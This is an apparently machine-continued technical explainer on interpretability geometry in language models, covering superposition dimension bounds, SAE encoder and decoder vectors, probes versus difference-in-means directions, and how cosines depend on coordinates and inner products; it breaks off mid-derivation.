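| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 30 | 312 | 2,756 | 12,434 |

In every column, the number of dimensions needed depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so a linear readout still allows exponentially many features for a fixed number of active ones. Doubling the number of active features, $k$, roughly doubles the dimensions needed with a general decoder but roughly quadruples them with a linear one.

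The proof that $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough uses the packing argument. Let each feature's probe vector equal its representation vector, and choose random directions with all cosines below $\varepsilon/k$. At most $k$ active features interfere with any readout, and each contributes less than $\varepsilon/k$, so the total error is below $\varepsilon$. Setting $c = \varepsilon/k$ in the packing formula and solving for $d$ gives $4k^2\ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions.

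The proof that nearly as many are necessary is harder. It can't simply show that some representation vectors must overlap, because with separate probe vectors such overlap need not cause errors. Garg and colleagues work instead with the table of all dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most $d$. The argument then runs as follows:

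1. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed $\varepsilon/k$ in magnitude.
2. One such entry is not enough to ruin a readout. But the theorem also applies to the smaller table for any subset of the features, provided that the subset has at least $m/(4k+1)$ members. Every subset of that size therefore contains an interfering pair.
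3. Draw a network of points, one for each feature, and connect the pairs that interfere. Turán's theorem, a result about such networks, implies that if every large group of points contains a connection, there must be many connections in total. There are enough that at least one probe vector has large dot products with $2k$ other features' representation vectors.
4. At least $k$ of those dot products have the same sign. An input that activates those $k$ features at full strength shifts the readout by more than $k \cdot \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$, which breaks the requirement.

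Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout hardly changes the result. For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for any readout that applies a threshold to a dot product. An increasing function such as ReLU cannot correct the order of two inputs that the dot product ranks wrongly. This is compatible with ReLU helping greatly in the toy models, where the loss was averaged over inputs and bad combinations of features were rare.

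### Every combination or most combinations

In 4,096 dimensions with a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, the packing construction guarantees correct readouts for every combination of only four active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. The set of active features is fixed first, the directions are then random, and the readouts have to be accurate only with high probability. Interference then mostly cancels, as in the estimate for a hundred active features, and a number of dimensions proportional to $k$ rather than $k^2$ is enough:

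$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With $\delta$ = 1%, 25 active features need 3,823 dimensions, so they fit into 4,096.

Neither standard describes a language model exactly. The guarantee for every combination covers mixtures of features that would never occur together in text. Vompa's guarantee assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, and this may not be true after training. Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

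Some evidence suggests that a more elaborate encoder helps in practice. The encoder of a standard SAE is a linear readout followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa compared it with an encoder that finds one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next. Both used up to 32 features per activation of the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing the activations with the standard SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for the step-by-step encoder. A third encoder, which repeatedly revised all its estimates together, did no better than the standard one and got worse with more steps, so repeated correction is not enough by itself. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature strengths in language-model activations, which the step-by-step encoder can remove first.

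### When representation vectors overlap

Interference depends only on the dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$, so each probe vector $b_i$ must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors $a_j$, but the representation vectors need not be nearly orthogonal to one another.

Suppose two features have representation vectors $a_1$ = (1, 0) and $a_2$ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. Let the probe vectors be $b_1$ = (1, -4/3) and $b_2$ = (0, 5/3). The four dot products are:

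| | $a_1$ = (1, 0) | $a_2$ = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ = (1, -4/3) | 1 | 0 |
| $b_2$ = (0, 5/3) | 0 | 1 |

If the features have strengths 2 and 3, the activation is (4.4, 1.8). Its dot products with the probe vectors are exactly 2 and 3, while its dot products with the representation vectors are 4.4 and 4.6. Whether the features interfere therefore depends on how the network reads them, and a cosine of 0.8 between their representation vectors isn't enough to show that they do.

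Cancelling the overlap requires longer probe vectors, which also magnify everything else in the activation. Both probe vectors here have length 5/3, whereas length 1 would be enough if the representation vectors were orthogonal. In general, cancelling a single overlapping feature with cosine $c$ requires a probe vector of length at least $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 1.67 for a cosine of 0.8 and 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99. With 100 other features active in 4,096 dimensions, the random interference would have a standard deviation of 0.26 for probes of length 5/3, compared with 0.16 for probes of length 1.

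Garg and colleagues show that representation vectors can overlap heavily with one another. They start with near-orthogonal directions, then add three times one shared vector to every representation vector and three times a different shared vector to every probe vector. These additions hardly affect the readouts if the two shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the original directions. But the representation vectors then have cosines of about 0.9 with one another, and each has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe vector. The number of dimensions needed still grows as $k^2\log m$, but the constant in their proof is 256 times as large.

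Limiting the vectors' lengths rules out such arrangements. If no vector is longer than 1 and every readout is within 0.1 of the true strength, a feature's two vectors must have a cosine of at least 0.9 with each other, and two features' representation vectors can have a cosine of at most 0.55. As the allowed error shrinks to zero, these limits approach 1 and 0. Exact readouts with vectors of length 1 would require each feature's two vectors to share a direction that is orthogonal to every other feature's direction. This is possible only if there are no more features than dimensions.

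Borobia and colleagues prove that the Welch bound also applies to the dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$ when separate probe vectors are used, once each probe vector is scaled to return 1 for its own feature. The cancellation in the two-feature example is exact only because there are as many dimensions as features and the network uses exactly the right probe vectors. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that a model's next layer may not use the ideal probe vectors, and treats its readout as those vectors plus some error. If the first probe vector in the example were (1, -1.2), the second feature at strength 3 would add 0.24 to the first feature's readout.

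## Choosing the vector that stands for a feature

The two-feature example showed that the overlap between two features depends on which vectors we compare. A feature's representation vector is what gets added to the activation, and its probe vector is used to read the feature from the activation. Researchers rarely know either vector exactly in real models, so they use one of five substitutes.

| Vector | Where it comes from | Writes or reads | What to compare it with |
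|---|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder vector | SAE training, no labels | writes | other decoder vectors, to find features that add the same thing |
| SAE encoder vector | SAE training, no labels | reads | other features' decoder vectors, to find what else could trigger it |
| Probe weights | a classifier fitted to labelled activations | reads | representation vectors, to find what disturbs the readout |
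| Difference-in-means vector | one class mean minus another | writes | other difference-in-means vectors or decoder vectors, to compare steering effects |
| Unembedding difference | two rows of the model's output matrix | reads | a steering or decoder vector, to predict a shift between two tokens |

An SAE feature has two vectors because the SAE uses one to detect the feature and the other to rebuild the activation:

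$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + c$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector, $d_i$ is the decoder vector, $f_i$ is the feature's strength, and $b_i$ and $c$ are biases. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Aligned Training* that it isn't obvious whether the encoder or the decoder vector is the "true" direction, and that in practice people use the encoder for detection and the decoder for steering.

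The unembedding matrix turns a model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. Subtracting its row for "king" from its row for "queen" gives a vector whose dot product with the final activation, taken after the model's last normalisation step, is the log odds of "queen" against "king". Nobody has to estimate this vector, because the model itself computes the dot product. The vector is less reliable for activations from earlier layers, because later layers still transform them.

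Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how well such products predict a feature's effect. They multiplied decoder vectors from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by the unembedding and picked features whose ten highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group. Removing one of these features from the activation changed its top token's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. As a control, they removed a feature with a decoder vector of similar length but no coherent tokens, at the same position in the same text. This changed the same token's score by at most about 0.13.

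### Why a probe differs from the difference in means

Probe weights and a difference-in-means vector can come from the same labelled examples and still point in quite different directions. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the two class means, and let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, the table of variances and covariances of the activation's entries among examples of the same class. A probe $w$ gives each activation the score $w \cdot h$. The two classes' average scores differ by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, and the scores within a class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good probe makes the gap large relative to the spread, and the direction that does this best is

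$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$, no other score separates them better than the projection onto $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, then approaches this direction as the amount of data grows. When activations vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales $\Delta\mu$, so $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta\mu$ are parallel.

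Suppose that French text adds (3, 0) to a two-dimensional activation. Texts also vary in formality, independently of their language. Each unit of formality adds (1, 1), and formality has a variance of 1. Random noise, also with variance 1, affects only the first coordinate. The difference-in-means vector for French is then (3, 0), and the formula gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ -3\end{pmatrix}$$

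The best probe points along (1, -1), at 45 degrees to the difference in means, (3, 0). It subtracts the second coordinate because that coordinate contains only formality, which also affects the first. A random French text scores higher than a random non-French one 98% of the time with this probe, compared with 93% for the difference in means.

The probe is the worse choice for steering. Adding its vector, (3, -3), to an activation adds two units of French, (6, 0), but also removes three units of formality, (3, 3). Adding (3, 0) makes the text more French without changing its formality.

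Multiplying the probe's weights by $\Sigma$ gives back (3, 0), so this operation converts a probe into an estimate of what the feature writes. A biased sample can still distort both vectors. If the French texts were also one unit more formal on average, the difference in means would be (4, 1) and the probe would be (3, -2), and both would respond to formality.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described the same problem for probes that separate true from false statements. If the statements also vary along another feature that is not orthogonal to truth, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction. In their experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and their directions had a stronger causal effect on the model's outputs.

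### How much the difference matters in language models

Researchers usually have fewer labelled examples than dimensions, and then $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, got around this by adding the same number $\lambda$ to every entry on its diagonal:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference-in-means vector, and a smaller $\lambda$ corrects more strongly for the covariance. They tried a range of $\lambda$ values for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare steering fairly, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount, and measured each direction's effect at that strength.

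The best probes had $\lambda$ near the average variance per dimension. They scored a random example with the property above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. In all six combinations of model and property, steering worked best at much larger values of $\lambda$, where the direction is closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the direction at the average variance steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. The sentiment results were less clear. Intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means, but in two of the three models this advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

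The directions near the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference-in-means vector, even though they all represent the same property and come from the same data. So a cosine of 0.3 between one study's probe and another study's difference-in-means vector is not evidence that the studies found different features.

This cosine also largely predicted how well a direction steers. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the component of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects behaviour, so the effect is proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine with $\Delta\mu$. Across the 14 directions in each combination, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but the predicted sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at the average variance was predicted to have 0.33 of the effect of $\Delta\mu$, but it had 0.64. Gemma's difference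 in means has a large component that helps with neither probing nor steering, which lowers every cosine with it. A difference-in-means vector is therefore sometimes a poor estimate of what a feature writes.

Two probes are also hard to compare by their weights, which can differ greatly in directions where activations hardly vary without changing the probes' scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore uses a weighted cosine, which replaces every dot product $u \cdot v$ with $u^\top S v$, where $S$ is the covariance of the test data. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well truthfulness probes carried over from one domain to another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variance lay in fewer than 100.

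### Two transformation laws

Vectors that write and vectors that read also behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose someone rewrites the network in the French example so that the second coordinate is twice as large and every weight that reads it is half as large. The network's output stays the same, but the vectors change:

| | Original | After doubling the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
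| French, representation vector | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Formality, representation vector | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| French, probe vector | (1, -1) | (1, -0.5) |
| Probe · French | 3 | 3 |
| Probe · formality | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of the French probe and French representation vectors | 0.71 | 0.89 |

In general, if the new activation is $Ah$ for an invertible matrix $A$, a representation vector $a$ becomes $Aa$ and a probe vector $b$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top b$. This keeps the dot product $b \cdot a$ the same, but the cosine can change. If we transformed the probe like a representation vector, it would become (1, -2). Its dot product with the new formality vector would be -3, so the readout would start to respond to formality.

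Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that researchers often overlook the difference between probe vectors and representation vectors because a computer stores both as lists of $d$ numbers. They prove that the only rule for converting probe vectors into representation vectors that is consistent under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that turns every vector into zero, so a useful conversion needs an inner product.

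A cosine between the two kinds of vector is still meaningful if one fixes an inner product and allows only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Rotations and reflections move both vectors in the same way. Uniform rescaling lengthens one and shortens the other without changing their directions. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector at their original length also requires fixing the overall scale.

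With the ordinary dot product, a smaller cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector means more random interference in the probe's readout. If the representation vector has length 1 and the probe vector is scaled so that their dot product is 1, the probe vector's length is 1 divided by the cosine. At a cosine of 0.5 the probe vector has length 2, so the random interference is twice as large as at a cosine of 1.

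The two laws matter in practice when researchers move vectors between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activation spaces of their three models. To transfer from one model to another, they applied the map between them to steering vectors, and the transpose of the map fitted in the opposite direction to probes. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred difference-in-means vectors had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vectors.

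### Encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature

Anyone can compute the cosine between an SAE feature's two vectors from the published weights. Liu and Deng did so for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. On Gemma-2-9B, the mean cosine was about 0.8 in each layer except the early ones, where it fell to about 0.55. The means were considerably lower at every depth in Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama-3.1-8B. By the rule above, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an encoder vector of length 1.25, and a cosine of 0.55 to one of length 1.8.

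Brzozowski and Chung measured the dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$ of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors instead of the cosine, because doubling the encoder vector and halving the decoder vector doesn't change the SAE's reconstruction and so shouldn't change the measure. In a minimal SAE with one feature and no biases, perfect reconstruction requires this product to be exactly 1. In real SAEs of every modern design they examined, many features had values near 1 but a substantial share had values near 0, a split that a mean can hide.

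A feature whose $e_i \cdot d_i$ is near 0 hardly responds to its own output, and Brzozowski and Chung suspect that such features are artefacts of training. The product correlated at 0.65 with how closely a second SAE rediscovered the feature, and at 0.32 with automated interpretability ratings. When they forced every product to equal 1 during training, features that never activate almost disappeared, and separate training runs produced more similar dictionaries. It makes sense to check this product before comparing a feature with anything else.

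### Decoder or encoder similarity for finding duplicates

For most features, it makes little difference whether the encoder or decoder vector is used. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope features to those of another SAE, once by decoder cosine and once by encoder cosine. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but for a smaller group the two methods gave different matches.

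Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that decoder similarity is the right test for duplicates. One of their reasons is that activations cluster around a common mean direction. A feature whose encoder vector was close to that direction would fire on nearly every input, so training pushes encoder vectors to be almost orthogonal to it, whatever the feature means. This reason is weak because vectors orthogonal to one direction can still differ along thousands of others, and Zhang and Wang measured decoder vectors at about 90 degrees to the mean direction as well.

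Encoder vectors can also be interpreted directly. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found many features whose encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input tokens, while almost none had decoder vectors that matched a coherent group of output tokens.

Their argument from the training objective is better. If two features had the same encoder vector and bias, they would always fire together at the same strength. The SAE could replace them with one feature whose decoder vector is the sum of theirs, giving the same reconstruction with fewer active features. Training therefore already discourages duplicate encoders, but it doesn't discourage two features from writing the same vector in different contexts.

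Zhang and Wang found two features with similar effects that a comparison of encoder vectors would have missed. The features come from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their encoder vectors have a cosine of 0.21 and their decoder vectors 0.74. The features fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder vector, scaled to the same length, in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both vectors raised the score of the same chosen token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94.

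This example covers only one pair of features and one output token. More broadly, the similarity between features' text descriptions rose with their decoder cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.42, so decoder cosine tracks meaning only moderately well. Whether the two features are duplicates also depends on their use. They are nearly interchangeable for steering, but a researcher who wants to detect possessives needs to distinguish between them.

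### Which vectors to compare for each purpose

Duplicate features can be found by comparing decoder vectors with each other, or by comparing difference-in-means vectors that use the same kind of comparison group. If a pair has a high cosine, the next step is to check how often the two features fire together, because they are duplicates only if they fire on the same inputs. Otherwise, they share an effect but have different triggers.

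The dot product of the steering vector with a readout vector predicts the effect of steering. For a choice between two tokens near the end of the model, the readout vector is the difference between their unembedding vectors. For a property with a good probe, it is the probe vector. Dot products with probes for other properties predict side effects. In the French example, the formality probe is (0, 1), so the dot product is 0 for the steering vector (3, 0) and -3 for (3, -3). If no trustworthy probe exists, the cosine between the steering vector and the property's difference-in-means vector is a rougher guide.

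The dot product of one feature's probe vector with the other feature's representation vector predicts cross-talk in a readout. For SAE features $i$ and $j$ this is $e_i \cdot d_j$, divided by $e_i \cdot d_i$ so that the value for feature $i$ with itself is 1. Unlike the cosines used to find duplicates, this ratio stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

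## Choosing the coordinates and the inner product

Most published comparisons nevertheless use the cosine between two decoder vectors or two difference-in-means vectors, which does depend on the coordinates.

### The same network with different angles

Suppose two features have representation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0, and the next layer computes 2x + 3y from an activation (x, y). If we insert a shear that turns (x, y) into (x + y, y) and change the next layer's weights from (2, 3) to (2, 1), the output is still 2(x + y) + y = 2x + 3y. The first vector is still (1, 0), but the second becomes (1, 1), and their cosine rises to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71.

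The next weights can undo any invertible matrix $A$ in the same way. The dot product of two transformed vectors is

$$(Au) \cdot (Av) = u^\top (A^\top A)\, v$$

so changing the coordinates has the same effect on angles as keeping the old coordinates and using a different inner product. For any two vectors that aren't parallel, some invertible map gives them any cosine strictly between -1 and 1. A large set of features leaves less freedom, because the Welch bound holds in every coordinate system.

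Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much the choice of coordinates affects similarity in trained image classifiers. Cain inserted an invertible map before the final layer and put its inverse into that layer's weights, which left the predictions unchanged. Cosines between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average for Digits (small images of handwritten digits) and by 0.05 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In Digits, about 1.6 of each activation's ten nearest neighbours, or 16%, were replaced. Cain reports this change as about 28%, which is one minus the overlap of 0.72 between the old and new neighbour lists, where overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list.

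The map's effect on similarity depends on how unevenly it stretches the space. Rotations left every cosine unchanged. With a map whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, the nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the CIFAR-10 activations, although the cosines changed by only 0.08 on average.

Cain had to add the map as an extra step. A ReLU layer can't usually produce sheared activations by itself, because ReLU acts on each entry separately. The objection to cosines is stronger where a network can absorb the map into its existing weights.

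### Which changes of coordinates are free

A map is free at some point in a network if existing weights can absorb it without changing the output. Yao and colleagues show that the free maps differ between parts of the same transformer.

In an attention head, which moves information between tokens, each token has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. The dot product $q \cdot k$ of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose doesn't change these dot products, and both multiplications can be built into the weights that compute queries and keys. The cosine between two keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice among weights that produce the same attention.

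Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by angles that depend on position. This restricts which changes of coordinates preserve attention scores, but we can still rescale each pair of key coordinates separately if we rescale the matching query coordinates by the inverse factor. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, -1, 0) have a cosine of 0. If we double the first two coordinates of every key and halve those of every query, all attention scores stay the same, but the cosine between these two keys rises to 0.6.

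This affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines. Yao and colleagues point out that it can discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. They suggest comparing keys by the squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other, averaged over the queries the model produces. Free maps don't affect this measure.

None of these maps changes the residual stream, so they are no objection to cosines measured there. The residual stream could have free maps of its own, since one could apply $A$ to everything that writes to it and $A^{-1}$ to everything that reads from it. Without normalisation, every invertible $A$ would be free. But most modern transformers apply a step called RMSNorm before each layer reads the stream. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give its formula:

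$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} \odot g$$

RMSNorm scales the activation to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$. The next layer's weights can absorb the gain, so only the division by length remains.

A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the division leaves it intact and the next weights can undo it. The division also removes any uniform scaling. A shear, however, changes some lengths more than others. Suppose each activation in the earlier example is scaled to length 1 before the next layer. Without the shear, the activation (0, 1) gives an output of 3. The shear changes it to (1, 1), which the division scales to (0.71, 0.71), and the adjusted weights (2, 1) then give 2.12. The activation (1, 0) still gives 2. The error depends on the activation, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it for every activation.

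In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the free linear maps are therefore rotations, reflections and uniform scalings, none of which change cosines. Some older models, such as GPT-2, use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of an activation's entries from each entry. The component along (1, 1, ..., 1) then has no effect on any layer's output, and free maps can change it arbitrarily, so it makes sense to remove it from both vectors before computing their cosine.

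Yao and colleagues audited common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them unchanged. The table gives a selection.

| Changes of coordinates | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| any invertible map | the number of dimensions that centred activations span; whether one subspace contains another; canonical correlations, which match up directions in two sets of activations |
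| rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | cosines and right angles; angles between subspaces; the leading principal components; which neighbours are nearest |
| rotations and reflections only | lengths and distances; the size of a steering push; an SAE's reconstruction error |

The dot product of a probe vector with a representation vector belongs in the first row. The last row implies that an SAE trained from scratch on sheared activations may learn different features, because SAE training minimises the squared reconstruction error, which the shear changes. One can still adapt an already trained SAE to the sheared activations by transforming its encoder and decoder vectors, and every feature then keeps its strength on every input.

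Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that particular set of weights. They add that if free maps can change an angle, anyone who wants to generalise from it must first show that it is stable across training runs.

### Dot product or cosine

A cosine that is unchanged by every free map can still be the wrong quantity for a given purpose. The simplest choice is whether to keep the vectors' lengths. A representation vector's length measures how much the feature adds to the activation, so predicting the size of an effect requires the dot product. The cosine is appropriate when only the directions are being compared.

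The length of a whole activation matters less than its direction, because RMSNorm removes the length before each layer uses the activation. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

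A standard SAE nevertheless detects features with a dot product, so a long activation raises every positive score. Naihin and Stambler replaced the score with

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|h\|^{a}\cos(h, e_i) + b_i$$

where $h$ is the activation after subtracting a learned centre, and training sets $a$, $b$ and $b_i$. At $a = 0$ the score depends only on the cosine, and at $a = 1$ it is a dot product up to an overall scale. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, training chose $a$ = 0.26 when all 65,536 features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the mean was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

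Both the standard and the new SAEs explained about 77% of the activations' variance. Naihin and Stambler tested how well the single best feature could classify texts. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 66.7% with the standard SAE and 81.3% with the cosine version with separate exponents. Most of the difference came from features that the standard SAE had not learned. Of the standard SAE's roughly 64,000 working features, about 56,000 had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of those features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors.

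The advantage isn't universal. The standard SAE was 3.5 percentage points better on sentiment, the gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points, and the advantage disappeared in the deep layers of models with LayerNorm. A language model that tried to describe the features rated about 20% of them interpretable in each kind of SAE. Still, the choice of score affects which decoder vectors there are to compare.

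### Subtracting the mean

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to cluster around a common direction. If each activation is a fixed mean $\mu$ plus independent variation that averages zero, the expected dot product of two activations is $\|\mu\|^2$, even if the texts are unrelated. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine between random pairs of activations of 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.62 in Qwen3-8B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B.

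Subtracting the mean can reverse the sign of the cosine similarity between two activations. For example, (3, 1) and (3, -1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, -1), which have a cosine of -1. Difference-in-means vectors don't need this correction because the shared mean cancels.

The mean should come from a broad sample of other text, not from the activations being compared. Subtracting the mean of two activations from each of them always leaves them pointing in opposite directions. More generally, if $K$ vectors of equal length add up to zero, the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(K-1)$. Centring the activations for the seven weekdays on their own mean would therefore give an average cosine of about -0.17 even if the days were unrelated.

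Centring also doesn't guarantee that cosines between activations reflect the property of interest. Sun and colleagues had the three models hold conversations in 30 personas and tried to identify the persona from the activation. They compared a linear probe with a method that looks up the ten activations with the highest cosines. The scores below are the probability of ranking a random example of a persona above a random example of the others, so 0.5 is chance.

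| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| cosine neighbours, all dimensions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| cosine neighbours, 10 dimensions from the probe's weights | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| cosine neighbours, 10 leading principal components | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Subtracting the mean changed the cosine method's scores by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 leading principal components didn't help either. The problem is that most of the variation in the activations has nothing to do with persona.

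For example, suppose two personas differ by 3 units along one dimension, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 100 other dimensions have noise with a standard deviation of 3. A probe on that first dimension correctly ranks a random pair of activations, one from each persona, 98% of the time. But the difference in persona adds only 9 to the squared distance between the two activations, while noise makes the squared distance vary with a standard deviation of about 255. For activations of similar length, ranking by cosine and by distance gives almost the same neighbours, so both methods miss the persona.

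Sun and colleagues found a different pattern for sentiment in single sentences from film reviews, where projecting onto the probe's dimensions made the cosine method worse in two models and barely better in the third. The two settings differ in several ways, including the amount of data, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Their results also concern cosines between whole activations, whereas estimating feature directions from labelled data already averages out most of the unrelated variation.

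### Whitening by the covariance of activations

Whitening gives every direction in activation space the same variance. In the example with 100 noisy dimensions, equalising the noise would cut the random variation in squared distance from about 255 to 28, with the persona still adding 9. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, whitening multiplies each centred activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and the dot product of two representation vectors becomes

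$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Cain recommends whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. The whitened cosine uses the inner product $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. If an invertible map $A$ turns $u$, $v$ and $\Sigma$ into $Au$, $Av$ and $A\Sigma A^\top$, the factors of $A$ cancel, so the cosine is the same in all coordinates related by such maps. This inner product applies to representation vectors, while probe vectors need $\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$, as in the weighted cosine for truthfulness probes.

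If $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, $\Sigma^{-1}u$ is the best probe for $u$, so the whitened dot product $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ measures how strongly a second feature $v$ changes that probe's output. In the earlier example, the vectors for French, (3, 0), and formality, (1, 1), have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 but a whitened cosine of 0, because formality does not change the output of the best French probe.

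Whitening can make independent features exactly orthogonal. Suppose there are $d$ of them in $d$ dimensions and they account for all the variance. Multiply each feature's representation vector by the standard deviation of its strength, and let the results be the columns of a matrix $F$. Then $\Sigma = FF^\top$, and the whitened Gram matrix is

$$F^\top \Sigma^{-1} F = I$$

The columns of $FR$ are also orthogonal after whitening for any rotation matrix $R$, because $FR(FR)^\top = FF^\top = \Sigma$. Infinitely many sets of directions therefore have this property, so we can't use orthogonality to tell which set contains the network's features.

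Whitening also magnifies directions in which activations hardly vary, where estimates are noisiest. In Cain's Digits network, the variances along the principal components ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one. The result also depends on the text sample and, when there are fewer examples than dimensions, on the constant that researchers add to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, as it does for probes.

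### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product based on the meaning of concepts instead of the statistics of activations. The model gives token $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)}$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector. Applying an invertible matrix $A$ to the unembedding vectors and $(A^{-1})^\top$ to the final activations leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't determine which inner product to use.

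Park and colleagues hold that concepts which can vary freely should be orthogonal, and they call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed to both languages at once. A causal inner product is one that makes every causally separable pair orthogonal.

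Let $\gamma_W$ be the unembedding direction of a concept $W$, for example the direction from "king" to "queen", and write the inner product as $u^\top M v$. The derivation of $M$ then has four steps:

1. Take $d$ concepts that are all separable from one another, scale their directions to length 1 under $M$, and make them the columns of a matrix $G$. Orthogonality means $G^\top M G = I$, so $M^{-1} = GG^\top$.
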